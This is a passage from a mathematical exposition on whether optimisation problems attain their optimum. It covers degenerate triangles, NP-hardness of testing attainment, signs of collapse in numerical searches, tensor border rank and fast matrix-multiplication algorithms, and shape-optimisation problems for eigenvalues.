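The triangle degenerates when the third corner goes to infinity or lands on the line through side c. The score tends to infinity in the first case. If the corner merges with an end of side c, d = 1/2 and the limiting score is 1. The best limiting score is 1/2, reached when the corner lands on the midpoint of c.

The most obvious triangles to try score well above 1/2. An equilateral triangle scores 2, and every right triangle with hypotenuse c scores 1. These examples don't rule out a minimum, but the formula does, because d is positive in a genuine triangle and the score is therefore always above 1/2. The formula also gives how close a triangle is to collapsing at a given score. At 0.5002, the third corner is only 0.01 from the midpoint of side c.

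The original question still has an answer, k = 1/2, because the inequality is strict. Every triangle satisfies a² + b² > c²/2, and any larger k fails for a sufficiently flat triangle. If some triangle had a² + b² = c²/2, then k = 1/2 would fail while every smaller k worked, and there would be no largest k. Similarly, there is no smallest K such that every triangle's perimeter is less than K times its longest side, because the equilateral triangle rules out K = 3 and every K above 3 works. With a strict inequality, a best constant exists exactly when no object attains it. Such a problem should therefore ask for the constant rather than for a triangle that achieves it.

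### Problems that always have an optimum

Sometimes a general theorem guarantees that the optimum is attained, which makes the five steps unnecessary. Such theorems can rely on the admissible set being compact, or on the score being coercive on a closed set. For polynomials, the degrees alone can be enough.

If a polynomial of degree at most 3 has a finite infimum under linear, non-strict constraints, and at least one point satisfies those constraints, then some feasible point attains the infimum. The case of degree 1 is linear programming. Frank and Wolfe proved the case of degree 2, and Andronov and colleagues proved that of degree 3. Such results are called *Frank–Wolfe type theorems*. Zhang (2020) remarks in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* that no algorithm is needed to decide whether the infimum is attained in these cases, since the answer is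 simply "yes".

The theorem fails once we allow a quadratic constraint. For example, we can minimise x subject to xy ≥ 1 and x ≥ 0. The points (0.01, 100) and (0.0001, 10,000) are admissible, but no point with x = 0 is, so the infimum is 0 and no point attains it. The curved boundary approaches the line x = 0 without meeting it, which the boundary of a region with finitely many straight sides can't do. Without constraints, a polynomial of degree 4 can already fail to attain its infimum, as y² + (yz − 1)² shows.

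Ahmadi and Zhang also mention that a finite infimum is attained if the objective is a convex polynomial and every constraint requires a convex polynomial to be at most 0. A convex feasible region is not enough. The region xy ≥ 1, x ≥ 0 is convex, but 1 − xy is not a convex function, so the theorem doesn't apply to the example above.

### Testing attainment is hard in general

Nie, Demmel and Sturmfels's method of minimising polynomials requires that a minimum exist, and they left open how to check this. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that the check is strongly NP-hard for polynomials of degree 4, even without constraints. *NP-hard* means that a fast test would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so no fast test exists unless P = NP. *Strongly* means that the problem stays hard even if all the coefficients are small.

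The proof turns logic puzzles into polynomials. Each puzzle has variables that are true or false, and each clause lists three variables or their negations and requires exactly one of the three to be true. With 1 for true and −1 for false, the clause "exactly one of a, b and c is true" becomes (a + b + c + 1)² = 0, since one 1 and two −1s add up to −1. The terms (1 − a²)², (1 − b²)² and (1 − c²)² are all 0 only when each variable is 1 or −1. The sum of all these squares is a polynomial s, which is 0 exactly at the solutions of the puzzle.

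Ahmadi and Zhang then combine s with f = y² + (yz − 1)², the polynomial without a minimum, by means of a switch λ:

p = λ²s + (1 − λ)²f.

The infimum of p is 0 for every puzzle, because we can set λ = 0 and let f approach 0. However, p attains this infimum only if the puzzle has a solution, in which case λ = 1 together with that solution gives p = 0. This is the only way to reach 0 because both terms must vanish, and since f is always positive, that requires λ = 1 and s = 0, which is impossible without a solution.

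With the single clause above, for example, we can make a true and b and c false, so p has a minimum. If we add the clause "exactly one of a, b and c is false", no assignment satisfies both, since one true statement among three leaves two false ones. The squares for the two clauses add up to 2(a + b + c)² + 2, so s is at least 2 everywhere, and p no longer has a minimum. We could therefore use a fast test of attainment to find out quickly which puzzles have solutions.

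As written, p has degree 6. The proof lowers the degree to 4 by replacing products such as yz with new variables and adding squares that vanish only when each new variable equals the product it replaces.

A second theorem proves the same hardness for a linear objective with quadratic constraints. Together with the Frank–Wolfe type theorems, this implies that for any fixed degrees of the objective and the constraints, either every problem with a finite optimal value has an optimum, or testing whether one exists is strongly NP-hard.

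The usual conditions that guarantee an optimum is attained are no easier to test. Ahmadi and Zhang show that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether a polynomial of degree 4 is coercive, or whether a set defined by quadratic conditions is closed or bounded. A tiny change in the coefficients can also make a bounded set unbounded. The condition (x − y)⁴ + (x + y)² ≤ 1 defines a bounded set, which lies inside the unit disc. If we subtract x⁴/1,000,000 from the left side, the set also contains the point x = y = 2,000 and every point farther out on that line. So it isn't safe to round the coefficients before checking whether a set is bounded.

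### What the theorem means for one problem

The hardness theorem concerns methods that must work for every polynomial, so it doesn't make any particular problem hard. The 16-point problem asks for the largest t such that every squared distance lies between t and 1. This is a linear objective under quadratic constraints, a class for which testing attainment is strongly NP-hard, but we still settled the problem's existence question in a few lines. The Heilbronn problem is in the same class if we write it as maximising z subject to every triangle having area at least z.

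The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no checklist is both quick and always conclusive. Some problems will end in the inconclusive case however carefully we carry out the five steps, and a general-purpose solver is not guaranteed to warn its user when there is no optimum.

A slow method can always decide whether the optimum is attained. The claim that some admissible point scores at least as well as every other is a statement about real numbers and polynomials, and Tarski and Seidenberg showed how to decide any such statement in finitely many steps. Ahmadi and Zhang also cite randomised algorithms for attainment, whose running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. That growth is no obstacle for a polynomial in two variables, but it is for 16 points in the plane, which have 32 coordinates, or 28 after we fix the position, direction and scale.

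A practical alternative is to look for a certificate, a formula that proves one of the guarantees and is easy to verify. Ahmadi and Zhang give one for the coercivity of x⁴ + y². For all real numbers x, y and γ,

−1 = (2/3)·[(x² − 1/2)² + (γ − 1/2)² + (γ − x⁴ − y²) + (x² + y² − γ² − 2)].

Multiplying out the brackets confirms the identity. If some point had x⁴ + y² ≤ γ and x² + y² ≥ γ² + 2, all four terms on the right would be nonnegative, but their sum would be negative, which is impossible. So every point where the polynomial is at most γ lies within distance √(γ² + 2) of the origin, and the polynomial is coercive.

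A computer can search for such formulas by *semidefinite programming*, a kind of optimisation with efficient solvers. Each level of the search allows higher degrees. Every coercive polynomial has a certificate at some level, but nobody knows in advance how high that level is, so a polynomial may still be coercive even if the first few levels produce nothing. A polynomial can also have a minimum without being coercive. For example, (x − y)² reaches its minimum at every point where x = y.

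## Recognising collapse during a numerical search, with matrix multiplication as the example

When comparing limiting scores is inconclusive, we can look for evidence in the search itself. We need to record the margin, the largest coefficients and the precision of the arithmetic as well as the best score so far, because the best score improves and then levels off whether the search is approaching an optimum or a degenerate limit.

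### Signs of collapse

The basic sign of collapse is a margin that keeps shrinking after the score has levelled off. For the flattened pentagons with score 3 − 4ε, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the score by only about 1% but divides the smallest distance by ten. Near a genuine optimum, both the score and the margin level off, the margin at a positive value. It is best to log both numbers at every improvement, since the final pair alone doesn't show whether the margin was still changing.

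During a collapse, the gap between the score and its limit is usually roughly proportional to a power of the margin (the smallest distance divided by the largest). The pentagons have a margin of 2ε and a gap of 4ε, so the gap is proportional to the margin itself. The thin triangles of height h in the first section have a gap of about 2h², which is proportional to the square of the margin. A log-log plot of the gap against the margin is therefore close to a straight line whose slope is the power.

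This works even if we don't know the limit. We take the scores at three margins, each half the one before. At margins of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, the pentagons score 2.84, 2.92 and 2.96. The gain halves from 0.08 to 0.04 when the margin halves, so the power is 1. If the gains keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 0.04 and the limit is 3.

In problems where parameters can run to infinity, their size plays the role of the margin. We can cap the coefficients, as with z in the polynomial y² + (yz − 1)², run the search, then raise the cap tenfold and run it again. A collapsing search ends at the cap both times, whereas a genuine optimum stays the same once the cap exceeds its coefficients.

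Another test is to restart the search from the final object with twice as many digits of precision. A genuine optimum stays put, and we learn more digits of its score. If rounding errors had halted a collapse, the search starts moving again and the margin shrinks further.

Finally, independent runs tend to collapse in the same way. Their coordinates may differ, as the position of the pentagon's middle corner does, so it is better to compare the limiting score and the power. Ten runs that stop at different margins but fall on one line in the logarithmic plot are much stronger evidence of collapse than a single run with a small margin.

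### False alarms

Slow convergence to a genuine optimum can look like collapse. Suppose we minimise x⁴ by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill. From x = 1 with step size 0.01, it reaches x ≈ 0.11 after 1,000 steps and x ≈ 0.011 after 100,000. The score x⁴ keeps falling as a power of the number of steps and never reaches 0, even though the minimum is attained at an admissible point, x = 0. We should therefore plot the gap against the margin rather than against the running time.

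A margin can also be small without shrinking to zero. If the best distance between two points is 0.001, the margin might be 0.0013, 0.00101 and 0.001 as we tighten the stopping rule. In a collapsing run, the margins would be something like 0.0013, 0.0002 and 0.00004.

Coefficients can grow merely through rescaling. Because ab equals (1000a)(b/1000), a search may drift toward huge and tiny factors without changing the product. Measuring a quantity that rescaling does not affect, such as the size of the whole product, avoids this problem.

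Even a real collapse doesn't prove that no optimum exists, because the optimum may be somewhere the run never goes. An example is the function (x² + x)/(x² + 1) from the previous section, with negative x now allowed. A hill-climbing search that starts at x = −5 moves left forever, and its score approaches 1 from below. It never reaches the maximum, which lies at a positive x.

### Tensors and their rank

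We can check each of these signs exactly for tensors. A *tensor* here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. Three vectors u, v and w give a tensor u⊗v⊗w, whose entry in position (i, j, k) is the product of the i-th entry of u, the j-th of v and the k-th of w. If none of the vectors is zero, this tensor is a *rank-one term*. The *rank* of a tensor is the least number of rank-one terms that add up to it. The *border rank* is the least number of rank-one terms whose sums come arbitrarily close to it, so it is never larger than the rank.

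A common task in data analysis is to approximate a given tensor by a sum of r rank-one terms. The error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. A best approximation always exists for matrices, but de Silva and Lim show in *Tensor Rank and the Ill-Posedness of the Best Low-Rank Approximation Problem* that one often doesn't exist for tensors.

Their basic example uses two vectors x and y that don't lie on one line. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let

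Aₙ = n(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n)⊗(x + y/n) − n x⊗x⊗x.

Each Aₙ is a sum of two rank-one terms. Multiplying out the first term gives n x⊗x⊗x, which the second term cancels, and leaves

Aₙ = A + (1/n)(x⊗y⊗y + y⊗x⊗y + y⊗y⊗x) + (1/n²) y⊗y⊗y,

where A = x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x.

As n grows, Aₙ converges to A. If x and y have length 1 and are perpendicular, the products in the error terms are also perpendicular and have length 1. The error is then √(3/n² + 1/n⁴), or about 1.73/n. Meanwhile, both coefficients grow like n.

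To measure this growth, we can multiply the lengths of the three vectors in each term by the size of its coefficient, then add the results for all terms. This sum, the *weight*, doesn't change if we lengthen one vector in a term and shorten another by the same factor.

| n | Error | Weight | Error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1735 | 20.15 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 0.01732 | 200.0 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.001732 | 2,000 | 3.46 |

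The error is therefore inversely proportional to the weight. De Silva and Lim credit the mathematician J. M. Landsberg with observing that A is the derivative of (x + ty)⊗(x + ty)⊗(x + ty) at t = 0. Aₙ is the difference quotient with t = 1/n. A difference quotient subtracts two nearly equal quantities and divides by a small number, which is why the coefficients grow.

The power relating coefficient size to error depends on the limit. De Silva and Lim also describe a three-term family for four-dimensional arrays that approximates a second derivative. Its error falls like 1/n while its coefficients grow like n², so halving the error makes the coefficients four times as large.

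### Why no best two-term approximation exists

The infimum of the error over all two-term sums is 0, because Aₙ comes as close to A as we like. A two-term sum attains this infimum only if A has rank at most 2. To show that A has rank 3, we take x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). The entries of A with first index 1 form the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those with first index 2 form the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The sum of s times the first matrix and t times the second has rows (t, s) and (s, 0), so its determinant is −s².

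Suppose A were a sum of two rank-one terms. We choose (s, t), not both 0, perpendicular to the first vector of one of the terms. That term then drops out of the weighted sum, and the other leaves a matrix of rank at most 1, whose determinant is 0. So s = 0, which means that the dropped term's first vector has second entry 0. The same argument applies to the other term, so neither term contributes to the entries of A with first index 2. But one of those entries is 1, so two terms aren't enough, and the definition of A uses three.

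Arithmetic precision also limits how small the error can get in this example. If x = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (−0.8, 0.6), the entries of both terms are comparable in size to n, and double-precision arithmetic rounds them by roughly n × 10⁻¹⁶. Beyond n ≈ 10⁸ these rounding errors exceed 1.73/n, so the error can't fall much below 10⁻⁸. With twice as many digits, it can fall to about 10⁻¹⁶, with coefficients near 10¹⁶. If A had rank 2, an exact decomposition with moderate coefficients would reach an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, and extra digits wouldn't noticeably change its coefficients.

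### How often this happens

De Silva and Lim prove that, for every size with at least two entries in each direction, the tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a set of positive volume that contains an open region. A randomly chosen tensor can therefore fall in this set, and changing its entries slightly may still leave it there. No real 2×2×2 tensor of rank 3 has a best two-term approximation.

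In many of these cases, the smallest error that two terms can approach is positive. A search then levels off at an error well above 0 while its terms grow without limit. Someone who watches only for errors close to 0 would miss this kind of collapse.

The growth is unavoidable when sums of r terms converge to a tensor of higher rank. We can write each term as a coefficient times three vectors of length 1. If all the coefficients stayed bounded along some subsequence, we could pick a further subsequence in which every coefficient and vector converges. The limit would then be a sum of r terms, which contradicts its higher rank. De Silva and Lim add that at least two coefficients must be unbounded, since bounded terms could not cancel a single unbounded one.

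The same reasoning explains the well-behaved cases. With one term, the coefficient equals the size of the tensor, so it can't diverge while the tensors converge. For matrices, we can always choose mutually perpendicular terms, which can't cancel, so their coefficients stay bounded.

### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight products of numbers. In 1969 Strassen found a method with seven. One of his products is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which he adds to the entries c₁₁ and c₂₂ of the result. Three lists of coefficients, one each for the a's, b's and c's, describe this step and together form a rank-one term.

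Multiplication of two 2×2 matrices can be represented by a 4×4×4 tensor. Each entry of the tensor corresponds to a choice of one entry from each matrix and one from the result. It is 1 if the product of the first two is a term in the third, and 0 otherwise, so eight of the 64 entries are 1. As Landsberg explains in *Geometry and the Complexity of Matrix Multiplication*, a bilinear algorithm with r products is a way to write the tensor as a sum of r rank-one terms. The least number of products is therefore the tensor's rank.

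The number of products matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. Applying Strassen's method to 2×2 blocks multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products instead of 64. Applying it recursively multiplies N×N matrices with about N^2.81 products, compared with N³ for the usual method.

An *approximate algorithm* is a sum of terms that only comes close to the tensor, and the border rank is the smallest number of products for which such algorithms can be as accurate as we like. For 2×2 matrices the rank and border rank are both 7, so approximation doesn't reduce the number of products needed. *New Lower Bounds for Matrix Multiplication and det3* (Conner, Harper and Landsberg, 2019) contains the first algebraic proof that this border rank is 7 that a person can check by hand.

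### Five approximate products instead of six

Approximation does help when one entry is 0. In 1979 Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani gave a sequence of rank-5 tensors that converges to a rank-6 tensor, the earliest explicit example that de Silva and Lim know of. It concerns 2×2 matrices with a₂₂ = 0. An exact algorithm needs six products, but for a small number ε we can use these five:

- P₁ = (a₁₂ + εa₁₁)(b₁₂ + εb₂₂)
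- P₂ = (a₂₁ + εa₁₁)b₁₁
- P₃ = a₁₂b₁₂
- P₄ = a₂₁(b₁₁ + b₁₂ + εb₂₁)
- P₅ = (a₁₂ + a₂₁)(b₁₂ + εb₂₁)

The entries of the result are

- c₁₁ = (P₂ − P₃ − P₄ + P₅)/ε
- c₁₂ ≈ (P₁ − P₃)/ε
- c₂₁ ≈ P₂
- c₂₂ ≈ P₅ − P₃

Multiplying out shows that c₁₁ is exact. The errors in the other three are εa₁₁b₂₂, εa₁₁b₁₁ and ε(a₁₂ + a₂₁)b₂₁.

For example, suppose the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct entries are 19, 22, 15 and 18. With ε = 0.001, the five products give 19, 22.008, 15.005 and 18.035. With ε = 10⁻¹⁷, the result should be far more accurate, but double-precision arithmetic rounds 2 + ε to 2. Then P₁ and P₃ are both 12, and the computed c₁₂ is 0 instead of 22.

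A 3×2 matrix splits into two L-shaped groups of three entries, so applying this method twice multiplies it by a 2×2 matrix using 10 products instead of 12. Conner and colleagues proved that no approximate algorithm for this task uses fewer than 10.

We can turn an approximate algorithm into an exact one by using more products. All the errors above are proportional to ε, so averaging the results for ε = 1 and ε = −1 cancels them. Only P₃ is the same in both runs, so this takes nine products, which is worse than six. For very large matrices, the overhead becomes negligible. Applying an approximate algorithm with r products to blocks within blocks, k levels deep, takes rᵏ products for each value of ε, but the number of values we need grows only in proportion to k.

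Border rank is therefore as good as rank for studying the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, which describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows with matrix size. An OpenAI model has shown that the exponent is 9/4, as Infobae reported in *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The accompanying lower bound is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n×n matrices. For n = 3 that is only about 6, so it doesn't determine how many products 3×3 matrices need.

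### The 3×3 case

In 1976 Laderman found an exact algorithm for multiplying 3×3 matrices with 23 products. No one has found an exact algorithm with fewer, according to *55 Additions Suffice for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication at Rank 23* (Karunaratne and Idamekorala, 2026). Smirnov found an approximate algorithm with 20.

The lower bounds depend on which coefficients we allow. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 22 products aren't enough in arithmetic modulo 2. They aren't enough with integer coefficients either, because reducing the coefficients of an integer algorithm modulo 2 gives an algorithm modulo 2 with no more products. *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) had already extended the previous bound to integer coefficients.

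| Type of 3×3 algorithm | Fewest products known | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, integer coefficients | 23 | 23 |
| Exact, real coefficients | 23 | 19 |
| Approximate, real coefficients | 20 | 17 |

Bläser proved the bound of 19, and Conner and colleagues proved the bound of 17. Approximate algorithms with 20 products exist, so the infimum of the error is 0 for 20, 21 and 22 products, but nobody knows whether any real coefficients attain it. A search with 22 products can therefore keep reducing its error forever, whether or not an exact algorithm exists.

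### Training a network with 22 and 23 products

Andreini, Bernardi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms*, studied this case with a small neural network whose adjustable numbers are the coefficients of a multiplication algorithm. In each run they fixed the number of products, started from random coefficients and trained on random pairs of matrices. For 3×3 matrices, they did seven runs for each number of products from 16 to 24.

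None of the 42 runs with 21 or fewer products brought the mean squared error below 0.001. With 22 products, one of seven runs did, as did four of seven with 23 and five of seven with 24. From these counts alone, 22 products might seem merely harder to train than 23.

They then refined the best run for each of the two numbers. They limited the size of every coefficient, reduced the error as far as they could, then raised the limit and continued from there. To measure the error, they compared all 729 entries of the resulting tensor with the correct ones and divided the size of the difference by the size of the correct tensor.

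With 23 products, the relative error fell to 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ at a weight of 76, which is indistinguishable from zero in double precision. With 22 products, it was still 0.20 at a weight of 74 and reached 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ only when the weight had grown to 630,000. Over nearly two powers of ten, the error was proportional to the weight to the power −1.02, so reducing the error tenfold took roughly a tenfold increase in weight. This power is almost the same as in de Silva and Lim's two-term example. Rounding would contribute only about 10⁻¹⁰ at a weight of 630,000, so it doesn't explain the remaining error.

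Elser had earlier found the same contrast with a different training method. About 64% of 1,000 runs with 23 products converged, while runs with 22 converged slowly and their coefficients kept growing. Elser tracked the largest single coefficient, which can grow merely because a term divides its size unevenly among its three vectors. The weight used by Andreini and colleagues doesn't depend on that division, so it avoids this false alarm.

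They take 23 as a working hypothesis for the real rank but don't claim a proof, because refinement explores only the neighbourhood of the runs they had. Their experiments with 4×4 matrices show why this caution is necessary. They added random noise to the coefficients of an exact 4×4 algorithm with 48 products, then tried to recover an exact solution. When the noise was 0.5 times the typical size of a nonzero coefficient, a standard least-squares method succeeded in all 100 attempts, but when it was 0.7 times the typical size, the method always failed.

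In eleven of the failed training runs, the error kept falling while the weight rose above 10,000, and in five of them the error was inversely proportional to the weight. These runs collapsed exactly as the 22-product run had, although the optimum exists and is not far from where they started.

None of 1,600 runs from completely random starts with 46 to 49 products found an exact solution, although exact algorithms with 48 and 49 products exist. A failed search with 46 products is therefore almost no evidence that 46 are too few. The 3×3 result is more informative because the same method finds a solution with 23 products.

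### From a small error to an exact algorithm

A cap on the size of the coefficients rules out collapse. The allowed coefficients then form a compact set and the error is continuous, so a best approximation exists for every cap. As we raise the cap, the smallest possible error with 22 products falls toward 0. An exact algorithm exists if and only if the error reaches 0 at some finite cap, since the coefficients of any exact algorithm are finite. A search can't by itself determine whether such a cap exists, because it may miss the best coefficients under a given cap.

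A tiny error under a cap on the coefficients does not prove that a solution is exact, either. The 23-product solution of Andreini and colleagues has no coefficient larger than 0.8, but the coefficients are long decimals with no visible pattern. The training does not favour whole numbers, and rescaling the vectors in a term turns simple coefficients into complicated ones. Rounding the coefficients to two decimals destroys the accuracy. To get an exact algorithm, one would have to find exact values near these decimals and check that they satisfy every equation.

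Requiring simple coefficients from the start is easier. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are only finitely many candidates for a given number of products, so a best one exists. The weight can't diverge either, because each vector for 3×3 matrices has nine entries and so length at most 3. Each term then has weight at most 3³ = 27, and 23 terms have weight at most 23 × 27 = 621. An incorrect candidate also can't come arbitrarily close to the correct tensor, because all entries are integers and any wrong entry is off by at least 1.

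The algorithm is then correct if it satisfies 729 equations in whole numbers, 27 with a right-hand side of 1 and 702 with a right-hand side of 0. Karunaratne and Idamekorala checked these equations for their 23-product algorithm with several independently written programs. Their AI agents had originally looked for an exact algorithm with 22 products but found none, and the project turned to reducing the number of additions. If the agents had only been asked to minimise an error, they could have kept reporting smaller errors.

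Other searches reach simple coefficients gradually. Stapleton, whose work Andreini and colleagues describe, trained an algorithm with 23 products by gradient descent, pushed its coefficients to −1, 0 and 1, and verified the result symbolically. AlphaEvolve, described in a 2025 white paper, evolved programs that searched for nearly whole coefficients for a range of matrix sizes. Its evaluation rounded the coefficients to the nearest integer or half-integer before accepting a decomposition as exact. This produced the first 48-product algorithm for 4×4 complex matrices, and Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic then found a version with rational coefficients.

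The values allowed in rounding can determine whether a search can succeed. For 3×3 matrices, rounding to whole numbers can never produce an exact algorithm with 22 products, because the result modulo 2 rules it out. It also rules out fractions with odd denominators, since they are defined modulo 2 as well. A search for 22 products must therefore allow irrational coefficients or fractions with even denominators, such as halves.

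## Proving that no optimal shape exists, or that one does

If the candidates in a search for an optimal shape or function drift toward collapse, they leave the same doubt as the search for 22 products. To remove that doubt, a proof has to cover every optimising sequence.

### From an optimising sequence to a list of limits

Most such proofs take an arbitrary optimising sequence, move and rescale its members so that they stay in a bounded region, and extract a convergent subsequence. They then list the possible kinds of limit and, for each degenerate kind, work out the best score that sequences converging to it can approach.

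By Blaschke's selection theorem, any sequence of convex sets inside a fixed ball has a subsequence that converges to a convex set. Convergence here means that every point of the nth set in the subsequence is within a distance d_n of the limit set, and vice versa, where d_n tends to 0.

We then compare the best of these limiting scores with the best admissible score, as in the finite-dimensional check before a search. For shapes and functions, we also have to prove that when a sequence converges to an admissible object, the object's score is no worse than the limit of the sequence's scores.

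### Convex plates that thin to a segment

When a flat convex plate with an insulated edge is heated unevenly, the temperature differences fade, and the most persistent pattern fades at a rate μ called the first nonzero *Neumann eigenvalue*. Equivalently, μ is the smallest value of ∫|∇u|² / ∫u² among functions u on the plate with average 0. Let the diameter d be the largest distance between two points of the plate. Multiplying every length by 10 divides μ by 100, so shapes can be compared by d²μ, which doesn't depend on size.

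Payne and Weinberger proved in 1960 that the score μd² is never below π² ≈ 9.8696. A rectangle with sides 1 and h, where h is at most 1, has μ = π² and d² = 1 + h², so its score is π²(1 + h²). This is 9.9683 for h = 0.1 and 9.8706 for h = 0.01, and it approaches π² as h approaches 0, so the infimum is π².

Other ways of thinning to a segment can give other values. For thin circular sectors, μ approaches 14.68, and for thin triangles whose third corner lies above the middle of the long side, it approaches 23.13. All three families converge to the same segment, but their widths vary along it differently, and μ depends on that variation even in the limit. The bound for this kind of collapse therefore has to cover every way of thinning.

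No convex plate attains π². For polygons, this follows from the inequality itself. Suppose a convex polygon had μ = π²/d², and let u be the function that gives this value. Only finitely many chords have length d, so we can choose a point P inside the polygon that lies on none of them. When a line through P rotates by half a turn, its two sides change places. Since u has average 0 over the whole polygon, the integral of u over the left side changes sign, so at some angle in between, u has average 0 on both sides.

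We cut along that line and apply the inequality to each piece. If either piece had a diameter below d, its bound would be higher than π²/d², and adding the two pieces would give the whole polygon a value above π²/d². So both pieces have diameter d and attain the bound. But no chord of length d lies along the cut, so the pieces have no such chord in common, and each has fewer of them than the polygon had. Repeating the argument leads to a piece with a single chord of length d. The next cut leaves one of its parts with no such chord, a contradiction. Circular sectors and other regions with infinitely many longest chords need a different argument, which gives the same result.

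### Electromagnetic cavities

A hollow body with perfectly conducting walls can hold electromagnetic oscillations only at certain frequencies. In *Shape optimisation of the first solenoidal Maxwell eigenvalue*, Henrot, Mazari-Fouquer and colleagues (2026) ask which convex body minimises the lowest of these frequencies for a given surface area. The eigenvalue λ is the square of the lowest angular frequency, in units where light has speed 1. It equals the smallest value of ∫|curl E|² / ∫|E|² among electric fields E that have zero divergence ("solenoidal") and meet the walls at right angles. Enlarging a body by a factor t divides λ by t² and multiplies the surface area by t², so the problem is equivalent to minimising their product over all convex bodies.

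In a cylinder, let the field point up, with a strength u that depends only on position in the base and vanishes at the side wall. This field is admissible, and its quotient is ∫|∇u|² / ∫u² over the base, the same as for a vibrating drum of that shape. Lowering the ceiling reduces the surface area without changing this value, which is why flat cavities do well. For a circular base of radius 1, the drum value is j² ≈ 5.783, where j ≈ 2.405 is the first positive zero of the Bessel function J₀.

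| Height of the cylinder | Surface area | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.12 | 3.489 | 241.1 |
| 1 | 12.57 | 5.783 | 72.67 |
| 0.1 | 6.91 | 5.783 | 39.97 |
| 0.01 | 6.35 | 5.783 | 36.70 |

As the height tends to 0, the score approaches 2πj² ≈ 36.34. A ball scores about 94.6.

If we normalise by volume instead of surface area, the score is the volume to the power 2/3 times λ. It tends to 0 along the same flat cylinders, so the infimum is only the trivial bound 0. Even with surface area, non-convex cavities can bring the score as close to 0 as we like, according to earlier work that Henrot and colleagues cite. Henrot and colleagues' first theorem is that the infimum is positive for convex bodies.

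The proof starts by rescaling an optimising sequence to diameter 1. By Blaschke's theorem, a subsequence converges to a convex set of dimension 3, 2 or 1. The arguments for collapse to dimension 2 and to dimension 1 both use the estimate that λ is at least a universal constant divided by the square of the middle semi-axis of any ellipsoid containing the body. This bound does not involve the shortest semi-axis, so flattening a body need not raise λ.

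If the bodies do not collapse, their limit contains a ball of some radius r, so the later bodies contain a ball of radius r/2 and have a surface area of at least πr². Each component of the magnetic field has average 0 over the cavity, and in a convex body ∫|curl B|² is at least the integral of the squares of all the field's first derivatives. The Payne–Weinberger inequality, which also holds in three dimensions, therefore gives λ ≥ π². The scores thus stay above a positive number, and the limiting body attains the infimum.

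If a sequence of bodies collapses to a segment, each body lies in a tube whose width w tends to 0 along the sequence. Then λ is at least a constant divided by w², and the surface area is at least a constant times w. The score is therefore at least a constant divided by w, which tends to infinity, so no minimising sequence can collapse to a segment.

**Collapse to a plane region.** Let d be the diameter of the body's shadow on the plane and w the shadow's width perpendicular to its longest chord. The shadow's area is at least dw/2, and the body's surface area is at least twice the shadow's, so the surface area is at least dw. Since λ is at least c/w² for some constant c, the score is at least cd/w, which is at least c because w is at most d.

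This excludes an infimum of 0 but doesn't show that a best body exists, since minimising sequences could still flatten into a planar set. Henrot and colleagues conjecture that they always do, and that the infimum is exactly 2πj², which no convex body attains.

They prove all of this for cylinders with a convex base. The lowest oscillation of a cylinder with base area A, base perimeter p and height ℓ is one of two types. If it is the drum type, the score is (2A + ℓp) times the drum value. This exceeds 2A times the drum value, which is at least 2πj² ≈ 36.34 because the circular drum has the lowest tone among drums of equal area. If it is the other type, the Payne–Weinberger inequality gives a score of at least 4π² ≈ 39.48. Every such cylinder therefore scores above 36.34, and only circular ones approach that value, as they flatten.

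For thin bodies whose thickness varies from place to place, constant thickness gives the lowest λ in the limit, and any other profile gives a strictly higher one. The proof assumes that the thinnest part stays above a fixed fraction of the thickest, so it doesn't cover lens-shaped bodies, which taper to nothing at the edge. The general case of planar collapse is open.

A further theorem excludes many bodies that are not thin. No minimiser has a boundary that is three times continuously differentiable and curves outward in every direction at every point, so no ball or ellipsoid is optimal. More generally, if a local minimiser has a boundary this smooth with positive mean curvature, some patch of the boundary must have zero Gauss curvature, like the side of a cone. Bodies with edges, corners or flat faces could still be minimisers.

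Finding a flat disc that scores 36.4 adds nothing to this, since the limit is already known. A single convex body scoring below 36.34 would refute the conjecture. It wouldn't prove that an optimum exists, though, because nobody has ruled out that tapering bodies approach an even lower value as they flatten.

### When concentration loses

Functions can also degenerate when all their variation gathers at a single point. For functions u on the unit disc that are 0 at the rim and satisfy ∫|∇u|² ≤ 1, let the score be the average of exp(4πu²) over the disc. The supremum of this score is finite by the *Moser–Trudinger inequality*, but it becomes infinite if 4π is replaced by any larger constant. An optimising sequence *concentrates* if |∇u|² gathers at one point while u tends to 0 everywhere else.

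For functions that depend only on the distance r from the centre, the substitution r = e^(−t/2), w = √(4π)·u changes the conditions to w(0) = 0 and ∫w′² ≤ 1, and the score to the integral of exp(w² − t) over t from 0 to infinity. As u concentrates at the centre, the variation of w moves off to large t.

Carleson and Chang calculated that the scores of concentrating sequences can approach at most 1 + e ≈ 3.718. To prove that a maximum exists, it is enough to find one function that scores higher. In the simplest family to try, w rises linearly to √L at t = L and then stays constant. The score peaks at about 3.57 near L = 9 and tends to 3 as L grows, so no function in this family exceeds 1 + e.

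Let w = t/2 up to t = 2, then √(t − 1) up to t = 1 + e², and e after that. The first two stretches each contribute 1/2 to ∫w′², so the function is admissible. Its score is e + (2/e)∫exp(v²)dv, with v running from 0 to 1, which is about 3.794. A maximum therefore exists, although the straight-line family alone would not have proved this.

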